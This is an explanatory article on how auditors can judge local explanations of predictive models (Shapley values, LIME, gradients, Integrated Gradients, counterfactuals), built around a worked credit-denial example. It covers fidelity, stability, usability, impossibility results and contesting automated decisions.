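# Fidelity, stability and usability of local explanations in audits, and the case for standard tests

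## What local explanations are and what auditors want from them

A local explanation is an account of why a predictive model produced one particular output, for example why it rated one loan application as a bad risk. People want these explanations because many models are too complex to read. Nobody can go through a neural network of a million weights line by line, as a loan officer can with a scorecard of ten. From 2016 onwards, researchers published methods that work out how much each input contributed to a single result without changing the model. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are among the best known. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a method closely related to SHAP for finding the reasons behind a declined credit application. The team worked in model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo.

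An auditor who relies on a local explanation needs to know whether it is true of the model, whether generating it again would give the same result, and whether it helps the person reading it. An explanation can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

### Scores, attributions and references

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, such as the entries in a credit file, and returns a score $f(x)$. An attribution is a second list, with one number per feature, that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The method that produces this list is the explainer. All the explainers discussed here are post-hoc, meaning that they run after training and do not change the model. This is convenient, but a post-hoc explanation may not follow the model's true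 rationale, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

Most attributions also need a reference, often called a baseline, which is an input $x'$ or a whole population against which the explainer compares the case at hand, $x$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies this by noting that when people blame something on a cause, they have in mind how things would have gone without it. The explainer then divides the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the input features. Common references include a row of zeros, the population average and a sample of training cases. Changing the reference can change every number in the attribution, even if the model stays the same.

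Local importance also differs from global importance, which concerns the model's behaviour in general. A lender's model may depend heavily on income across all its customers and still have turned down one well-paid applicant over a missed payment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that the reverse can also happen, when a feature that hardly matters overall decides a single case.

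### Who audits, and what they want to establish

Inside a bank, model validators are the first to check models that colleagues have built or the bank has bought. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US banking agencies say that validators examine a model's "conceptual soundness", which covers its design, assumptions and choice of data. The agencies mention interpretability measures as a practical way to do this when checking the theory behind a model is impractical. A validator therefore reads an attribution to learn whether the model relies on sensible factors, and whether those factors move its output in a sensible direction. Internal audit separately judges whether the validation was rigorous. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, so it does not specify how good an explanation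 has to be.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, discuss what regulators can do about models that firms struggle to explain. Supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain their AI models and are unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand, according to the summary in Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*. Supervisors therefore care as much about whether a bank understands its own model as about any single denial.

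Outside auditors include the national audit offices that examine government. These offices usually encounter machine learning in a special performance or compliance audit, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. They want to know whether a public body's system does its job and follows the rules. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written a shared catalogue for such audits, which the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* announces. Explanations also matter to applicants, because a US lender must give them the principal reasons for a denial.

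### One denied applicant

A lender's model predicts default from four yes-or-no facts: a past delinquency, a run of recent credit inquiries, a short credit history, and high utilisation, meaning that the applicant has drawn most of the available credit. The effects come from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Delinquency adds 3 to the score and inquiries add 2.5. Short history and high utilisation add 4 when they occur together, and nothing when only one of them is present. An effect of that kind, which appears only when features combine, is an interaction. With 1 for yes and 0 for no,

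$$s(x) = 3\,x_{\text{del}} + 2.5\,x_{\text{inq}} + 4\,x_{\text{hist}}\,x_{\text{util}}.$$

The score is in log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. Nair and colleagues prefer this scale because modellers typically fit credit models on it, and the model is likely to be simpler there than in raw probabilities. The reference is an approved applicant with none of the four problems. Scores are measured from that applicant's log-odds, so zero does not mean an even chance of default. The denied applicant has all four problems and scores $3 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.5$, which multiplies the odds of default by about 13,000. This gap is enormous, but the round numbers keep the arithmetic short.

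### Sharing out the score with Shapley values

Delinquency plainly accounts for 3 points and inquiries for 2.5. The remaining 4 are harder to assign, because neither history nor utilisation produces any of them alone. Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of the same shape in 1953, when he worked out how players in a cooperative game might divide their joint winnings. Applied to features, the method starts from the reference, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each switch. It then averages over every possible order:

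$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a set of features already switched, and $v(S)$ is the score after those switches. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$.

For delinquency, the bracket equals 3 whatever $S$ contains, and the fractions sum to 1, so its attribution is 3. Inquiries get 2.5 in the same way. For short history, the bracket equals 4 if $S$ contains utilisation and 0 if it does not. Of the four sets that contain utilisation, utilisation alone has weight $\frac{1!\,2!}{4!} = \frac{1}{12}$, utilisation with either delinquency or inquiries also has $\frac{1}{12}$, and all three together have $\frac{3!\,0!}{4!} = \frac{1}{4}$. The four weights sum to $\frac{1}{2}$, so history receives $\frac{1}{2} \times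 4 = 2$. Utilisation receives 2 by symmetry. The full attribution is 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, which sums to 9.5.

The two attributions of 2 are averages. Adding short history moves the score by 4 or by nothing, depending on utilisation, and no change to a single feature in this model ever moves it by 2. The attributions are also local, so a second applicant with a short history but low utilisation would get an attribution of 0 for history from the same model.

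Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this calculation as SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when a change to the model increases that feature's effect. The proof assumes one definition of $v(S)$, the score when only some features are "present", but definitions differ. SHAP defines it as the average prediction over a population, given the known features. The calculation above fills in the other features with one reference applicant's values, a version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, named Baseline Shapley. They found that the versions give very different results, and argued that the uniqueness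 proof is therefore not a meaningful reason to trust any one of them. A lender that says only that it used Shapley values has not fully described its method.

### LIME, gradients and Integrated Gradients

LIME treats the model as a black box and fits a simple one to it near the case in question. The explainer creates neighbours of the applicant by switching some features off at random, asks the model for a score on each, and gives closer neighbours more weight. It then fits a linear formula $g$ by making the weighted squared error

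$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of neighbour $z$. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features in the formula, so that a person can take it in. The coefficients are the attribution.

The user decides how fast the weights fall off with distance, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose the explainer uses all sixteen yes-or-no combinations of the four features and multiplies a neighbour's weight by $w$ for each feature that differs from the applicant's. The coefficient on short history is then $4/(1+w)$. With equal weights ($w = 1$) it is 2, the same as the Shapley value. As $w$ shrinks towards zero and only the nearest neighbours count, it rises towards 4. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular set of weights makes this regression return Shapley values exactly, and their Kernel SHAP method uses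 it. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb. Nair and colleagues rejected LIME for credit denials because the declined applicant and the approved reference may lie too far apart for one straight-line fit to cover both.

A gradient measures how fast the score changes as one feature moves slightly from the applicant's value and the others stay fixed. Gradients need continuous features, so suppose history and utilisation can each take any value from 0 to 1. For the applicant, both are 1, and the gradient for each is 4. Gradients are a poor guide to importance where a model's output is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so it assigns no importance to the function's only feature.

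Integrated Gradients, their remedy, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the reference to the applicant:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Along the path, the slope for history is $4\alpha$, which grows from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The attributions always sum to the difference between the two scores, but they need not match Shapley values. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one method over the other "somewhat subjective".

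| Attribution for the denied applicant | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| LIME, nearest neighbours only | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 9.5 |

All five rows describe the same model and the same person, and none contains a calculation error. They differ only in how they treat the interaction. History and utilisation outrank delinquency in two rows and come last in the other three.

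### Fidelity, stability and usability

Fidelity, which many papers call "faithfulness", is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour. One way to test it is to remove the delinquency from the applicant's file, change nothing else, and check whether the score falls by 3. It does, from 9.5 to 6.5. Removing only the short history lowers the score by 4, but its Shapley value is 2. The difference is an error if the auditor reads the 2 as a forecast of what removing the short history would do, but not if the auditor reads it as a fair share of the total gap. Fidelity is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They want researchers to establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

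Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. That may be a rerun of the explainer, a slight change to the input or a retraining of the model, and an auditor has to say which. If the lender reruns the exact Shapley calculation on the applicant's file tomorrow, delinquency will still head the list, because the calculation covers all sixteen combinations and involves no random sampling. LIME draws its neighbours at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their weighting made it fairly robust to this, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the fitting of LIME as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Stability does not guarantee fidelity, since an explainer that attributed every denial to delinquency would be perfectly stable but frequently wrong.

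Usability is whether the intended reader makes better judgements with the explanation than without it. If the applicant pays down the credit cards, the score falls by 4, to 5.5, but a validator who reads 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 may guess that it falls by 2. Usability also depends on who is reading, though Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no user can understand a linear formula with hundreds of active features, even if they can inspect each weight.

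### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Suppose an explainer returned 5 for delinquency, 4.5 for inquiries and 0 for the other two, for a total of 9.5. A loan officer would find these numbers convincing, because loan officers worry about missed payments and a rush for new credit. But they are wrong about this model, because they leave out an interaction worth 4 points. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguish it from fidelity. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction.

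Standard methods can produce false attributions of this kind even when nobody intends to mislead. Sundararajan and Najmi found that some versions of the Shapley calculation give non-zero attributions to features the model never uses. This can happen when the explainer fills in missing features from population averages. For example, the lender's data might also record how many cards each person holds, and people with many cards might tend to have high utilisation. Even though the model ignores the number of cards, knowing that number shifts the average prediction. The number of cards therefore receives some of the attribution, and "too many cards" looks like a sensible reason.

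Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd because the model relied on irrelevant words, and a more sensible-looking explanation would have hidden that fault.

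Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of fidelity should not involve human judgement. People who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Asking experts which features should matter does not test fidelity either, because it measures what the model ought to do. They give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when it highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions even though the highlights did not reflect the model's reasoning. Usability is therefore worth measuring, but not as evidence of fidelity.

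Recent work on language models offers less direct evidence for the same point. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compared how well attributions matched human rationales with how well researchers could recover the model's internal circuits, and found no consistent relation. RoBERTa-family models had some of the best matches with human rationales but often comparatively weak circuit recovery, while several BERT models showed the reverse. The study compares models and does not test the attributions themselves, so this evidence is suggestive at most. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which covers language models' explanations of their own answers, cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

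## Deciding which audit questions an attribution can answer

An attribution, such as the denied applicant's 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, divides one score among the features of one file. Auditors of a single decision usually want to know whether the model used a certain feature, how it treats similar people, what would have changed the decision, or whether the decision was wrong. These questions concern other files, such as the same applicant's file with lower utilisation, or facts outside the model, such as whether the applicant would have repaid.

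A second model shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose another lender's score has no interaction:

$$t(x) = 3\,x_{\text{del}} + 2.5\,x_{\text{inq}} + 2\,x_{\text{hist}} + 2\,x_{\text{util}}.$$

The second lender's model also gives the applicant a score of 9.5, and both Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients again return 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. Suppose both lenders decline anyone who scores 7 or more. If the applicant pays down the cards, the first lender's score falls to 5.5, low enough for approval, but the second lender's falls only to 7.5. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution whether paying down the cards would lead to approval. The auditor can find out by rescoring the file once with utilisation set to zero.

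*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics. An attribution reduces a complicated function to a short list, much as a mean reduces a dataset to one number. In the paper's terms, such a summary has an interpretation only if it clearly answers an intuitive question. A counterfactual explanation does this by giving a similar case that would have received a different decision, which shows what would need to change, though only for that one person. Attribution methods aim to show which features were important, but they disagree so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. This criticism applies more to the word "important" than to any single method. A Baseline Shapley value, for example, is an exactly defined average, although auditors rarely need that average.

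### Two meanings of "uses a feature"

An auditor who asks whether the model uses a feature may want to know whether changing only that entry in the file changes the score. Rescoring the edited file answers this. The auditor may instead want to know whether the model treats the feature as a sign of default, which is a separate question.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model adjusts the reading for age. Age therefore has weight in the model, although age alone provides no information about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. In the simplest case, the first feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is the outcome and the suppressor $X_2$ is noise unrelated to $Y$. The best model is $X_1 + X_2$, which cancels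 the noise and recovers $Y$ exactly.

Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and common versions of SHAP all assign importance to suppressors. A large attribution for a protected characteristic, such as sex, may therefore mean that the model is removing the influence of sex from some other feature, or that it is penalising women. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know how the features relate to one another and to the outcome, which an attribution does not show. The attribution describes the formula correctly, since editing $X_2$ alone does change the score, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the world.

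### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's other predictions that the reader could not work out from the explained prediction alone. They first posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it in November 2026.

They begin with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of all the functions that the model could be, given what the reader already knows. If the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, $\mathcal{F}$ contains every decision tree. The reader then learns the prediction for one case, $x_0$. That leaves only the functions that agree with it:

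$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

Next comes the explanation, $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$, which leaves only the functions that would also have produced the same explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

An explanation can narrow the set of possible functions without helping to answer the audit question, because it may exclude only functions that make no practical difference. For example, a decision tree's score is flat except at its splits, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient excludes trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values, but the remaining trees can still make any predictions about other people that were possible before.

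The definition therefore compares predictions. Draw a random sample $S$ of other cases, and list every combination of predictions that the functions in each set could make on it. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the second list is shorter:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0.$$

The credit model shows how little an attribution has to rule out to be informative. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every way of scoring the sixteen yes-or-no combinations. The attribution rules out a model that gets all 9.5 points from delinquency, so it is informative as long as all sixteen combinations can occur. But it is consistent with both $s$ and $t$, so the auditor cannot tell what paying down the cards would do. If the auditor also assumed that the model had no interactions, only $t$ would remain and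 the attribution would answer the question. The original lender's model does have interactions, so that answer would be wrong. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

The theorems cover four kinds of explanation. One is the anchor, a rule such as "a past delinquency and recent inquiries", reported with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

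| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a cap on the slope; all polynomials | Functions with caps on both the slope and how fast it changes; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor | Decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Decision trees up to a fixed depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
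| Counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth and continuous functions, if the search finds just some case with a different decision | The same functions, if the search is certain to find the nearest such case |

The gradient result is easy to reproduce. The denied applicant's gradient for utilisation, $u$, is 4. Subtracting a ripple, $0.01\sin(1000(u-1))$, from the score never moves it by more than 0.01, but changes the gradient at $u = 1$ to $4 - 10 = -6$. A cap on how fast the slope can change, which is roughly a cap on curvature, makes the gradient at one point hold approximately at nearby points. A cap on the slope itself is not enough, because the slope could still swing from one extreme to the other over a tiny distance.

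SHAP fails on deep trees for a different reason. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its scores for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can put every other person in the sample into a tiny separate compartment that contains no such cases. It can then give those people any scores and still produce the required SHAP values. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ compartments, so it cannot do this when the sample is large enough.

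Even exact contributions can be uninformative. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution correctly. But if those functions can jump freely, the contribution of an income of $40,000 does not restrict the contribution of an income of $41,000. More explanations do not help, because the negative results extend to any finite number of them.

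These theorems concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. A trained model is unlikely to be the strangest function in its class, but the team leaves probabilistic arguments to future work. The positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region. If a lender documents the depth of its trees, a reader can learn something from SHAP, but the theorem does not establish how much.

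### Guessing how the model behaves nearby

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies a more specific inference, from an attribution to how the model responds when one feature changes slightly. Its main result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score over the reference. When a model has no interactions between features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get in a model made up of that feature's term alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

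Suppose utilisation, $u$, has a separate effect on the score, the applicant's utilisation is 0.8, and the reference is 0. In model A, utilisation adds $2.5u$. In model B, it adds $5u$ up to $u = 0.6$ and $3 - 5(u - 0.6)$ after that. Both models add 2 points at 0.8 and nothing at the reference, so any complete and linear method must give utilisation an attribution of 2 in both. If the applicant reduces utilisation to 0.7, the score falls by 0.25 in model A but rises by 0.5 in model B.

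Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in general. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class contains a model that has both. They then treat the user's guess as a hypothesis test, for example of whether the score rises or falls with utilisation. Specificity is the chance of accepting the starting hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each for the least favourable model. For any test that looks only at the attribution,

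$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no such test can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem applies only if the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and the reference includes values outside that neighbourhood. The model class must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Linear models are not rich enough, and common attribution methods describe them correctly. The theorem also does not cover the four yes-or-no facts in the credit model. The proof does not depend on correlation between features, and a separate impossibility result covers collinear features.

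The theorem is about the worst-case model, and a lender might argue that real models behave better, so the team also looked at averages. For the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with a suitable reference and $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the features to which the output was most sensitive. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. SHAP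 may have calculated its own quantity correctly and still done poorly, because it compares a case with a whole population, while the task was about small changes to a single case.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an applied example of this mistake, a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival in the trial. A feature can also have a Shapley value of zero because its effects cancel out between the reference and the case.

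Their alternative is to query the model directly. They calculate that if a 5% change in ten input features can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 queries would detect the effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A single feature needs about five queries. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise the queries could miss a spike between two tested values. Verifying explanations that a company supplies also requires queries.

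### Contesting a decision

An applicant who accepts the lender's judgement may want to know how to get a better result next time, which researchers call recourse. A counterfactual suits this purpose, although it may ignore links between features, such as the effect of income on savings. Applicants need a different kind of evidence to contest a judgement they think was wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that explanations alone do not give people enough grounds to overturn a decision. Suppose LIME shows that a rejected loan applicant would have had a better chance by asking for a larger loan, which looks like a mistake. Even if the applicant is right that a larger loan should not help, and LIME fits the model closely, it follows only that the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near the applicant.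 The paper proves similar results for counterfactuals and anchors. When these explanations clash with a correct intuition, they can show that the model would decide wrongly about someone similar. Most models make such errors, so the applicant's own denial may still be correct.

They propose three better grounds for challenging the denial. First, the lender may have used wrong data. If the delinquency belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting the file lowers the score from 9.5 to 6.5, which is below the cut-off. The lender could then defend the denial only by doubting its own model. Second, the applicant may have relevant evidence that the model did not use, as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay.

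The remaining ground is that equally good models reach different decisions about the applicant. Suppose the lender could have trained 100 equally good models with the same data and methods, changing only minor choices such as the random seed, and 70 would decline the applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 models are wrong, so the chance that the lender made the wrong decision is at least 30% unless it has a reason to prefer the model it chose. How high this chance must be before the lender should concede is a policy choice.

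Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They hold that evidence makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. To contest a rejection, a job applicant may need to know only that a white candidate with the same file would have got an interview. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should reverse a decision and set discrimination aside.

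Huang and Grote are still pessimistic about the counterfactuals that companies usually provide. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so a company can disclose only the harmless ones. Changing an applicant's race or sex alone may make no difference even when changing both would reverse the decision, so a proper check has to cover combinations. Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find data errors. In one of their examples, a bank rejects a mortgage application because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. The applicant would discover the error only if the counterfactual happened to mention that ratio, but would see it at once in a copy of the record.

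Both papers recommend letting people put their own what-if questions to the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because unlimited queries could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private data. They would also provide case workers to help people choose what to ask. This costs more than sending out an automatic explanation. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it already entitles people to much of this evidence, but this interpretation is not settled law.

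### Using a readable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models that people can read directly when the stakes are high. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin holds that no explanation simpler than the model can match it perfectly, since a perfect one could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader does not know which cases are wrong.

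An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

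Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance much more. In criminal justice, a three-rule model that used only age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. This is a strong argument for using readable models in credit scoring, where the data are also tabular. A validator who could read the formula for $s(x)$ would see at once that history and utilisation matter only together, which the attribution of 2 and 2 does not show.

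Simple models do not remove every difficulty, however, and Haufe and colleagues note that they have suppressors too. The model $X_1 + X_2$ is easy to read, but a reader who did not know how the data arose would probably conclude that $X_2$ predicts the outcome. An auditor also has to assess the model the lender uses, even if the recommendation is to replace it.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies to Rudin that approximate explanations can still produce knowledge if researchers state their limits and test what they suggest. Its main example is a study of type 2 diabetes, in which Klein and colleagues trained models on images of pancreatic tissue. The explanations only suggested that fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin, might be important. The evidence came from the researchers' later measurements, which showed that islets were significantly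 closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

Oh's defense concerns scientific discovery, relies on one case study, and does not specify how accurate an approximation has to be. But auditors can also use explanations as leads to check. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the classifier for posts about religion, Ribeiro and colleagues could check the lead by counting how often the word appeared in each class. Günther and colleagues also accept explanations as a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm.

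For decisions with higher stakes, they suggest giving the reader the explanation together with a known limit on the model's complexity. They concede part of Rudin's case here, since the limit makes the model simpler, but it does not make the model readable. SHAP is informative for decision trees of depth 10, which can have 1,024 end points, too many for most people to take in.

### Matching the evidence to the question

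An auditor can go through the following list before asking the lender for an attribution.

| Audit question | Suitable evidence | Extra assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| How does this score divide among the features, compared with a reference? | An attribution | The method and the reference suit the purpose |
| Does the score respond to this feature here? | Rescoring the file with only that feature changed | For continuous features, a limit on how fast the score can change between tested values |
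| Does this feature carry information about default? | Outcome data, and knowledge of how the features affect one another | The assumed causal links are right |
| How does the model treat similar people? | Rescoring similar files | An agreed meaning of "similar"; for people not tested, a limit on the model's complexity |
| What would change the decision? | A counterfactual, confirmed by rescoring | The applicant can make the change without altering other features, and the lender keeps the same model and cut-off |
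| Did a protected characteristic decide the case? | Rescoring with that characteristic changed, alone and in combination with others | No other feature acts as a stand-in for it |
| Was the decision wrong because of bad data? | A corrected record and a new score | The model is right when its data are right |
| Was the decision wrong for another reason? | New evidence about the applicant, or the decisions of equally good models | The new evidence is relevant enough to change the risk, or the lender has no reason to prefer its own model |
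| Is the model reliable enough to use at all? | Accuracy on cases kept out of training | Future applicants resemble those cases |
| What should the audit investigate next? | An attribution | Someone will test the lead by other means |

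## Stating what the explanation claims before testing it

An auditor who has chosen an attribution as evidence still has to specify what its numbers mean. "Delinquency mattered most" can't be tested as it stands, because it can be true under one set-up of the explainer and false under another, even for the same model and the same file. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that give an attribution its meaning: what a missing feature means, the reference, the path from the reference to the case, the neighbourhood that counts as local, and the quantity that the explainer divides among the features. Each method uses only some of these. For example, LIME needs a neighbourhood and Integrated Gradients needs a path.

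### Five choices behind "this feature mattered"

As seen earlier, the neighbourhood affects LIME's coefficient for short history, which ranges from 2 to 4 depending on how fast the weights fall off with distance. The path can matter even more. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, which gives history and utilisation 2 each. If the path instead raises utilisation from 0 to 1 before raising history, the score does not move while utilisation rises, because history is still 0. Raising history then adds all 4 points, so history gets 4 and utilisation gets 0. The opposite order swaps the two numbers, and the attribution sums to 9.5 either way.

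Changing the reference can also reorder the list. An approved applicant with a short history and no other problem scores 0, the same as the reference used so far, because a short history adds nothing to the score without high utilisation. If this applicant becomes the reference, the denied applicant gets 0 for history, because both have short histories, and 4 for utilisation, which becomes the largest entry.

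The quantity being explained matters because features can interact on one scale but not on another. Suppose the reference applicant has a 1.6% chance of default. Removing the inquiries lowers the denied applicant's log-odds of default by 2.5, whatever else is in the file. It lowers the probability of default by 5 percentage points if the delinquency stays on file, but by 44 points if the delinquency has already been removed. An explainer that attributes probability therefore has to divide among the features an interaction that the log-odds formula does not contain. Some methods for neural networks, such as DeepLIFT, pass a quantity backwards from the output through the layers, so the auditor also needs to know which quantity each layer has to preserve.

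### What a missing feature means

Let $x_S$ be the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and let $\bar{S}$ be the remaining features. The two main definitions of $v(S)$, the score in the Shapley formula when only the features in $S$ are present, are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

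The interventional version, on the left, fills in the missing features from randomly drawn reference cases, ignoring any link with the known features. Baseline Shapley is the special case with a single reference case. The conditional version averages over people who share the applicant's known values. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

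Suppose the comparison population consists of applicants with short histories, so that high utilisation adds 4 to any score. Half of them have high utilisation. The lender again records whether each person holds many credit cards, but the model does not use this information. Many cards are held by 80% of the people with high utilisation and 20% of the others. Delinquency and inquiries are unrelated to utilisation or the number of cards, so we can ignore them here. The denied applicant has high utilisation and many cards.

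| What the explainer knows | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Many cards | 2 | 3.2 |
| High utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

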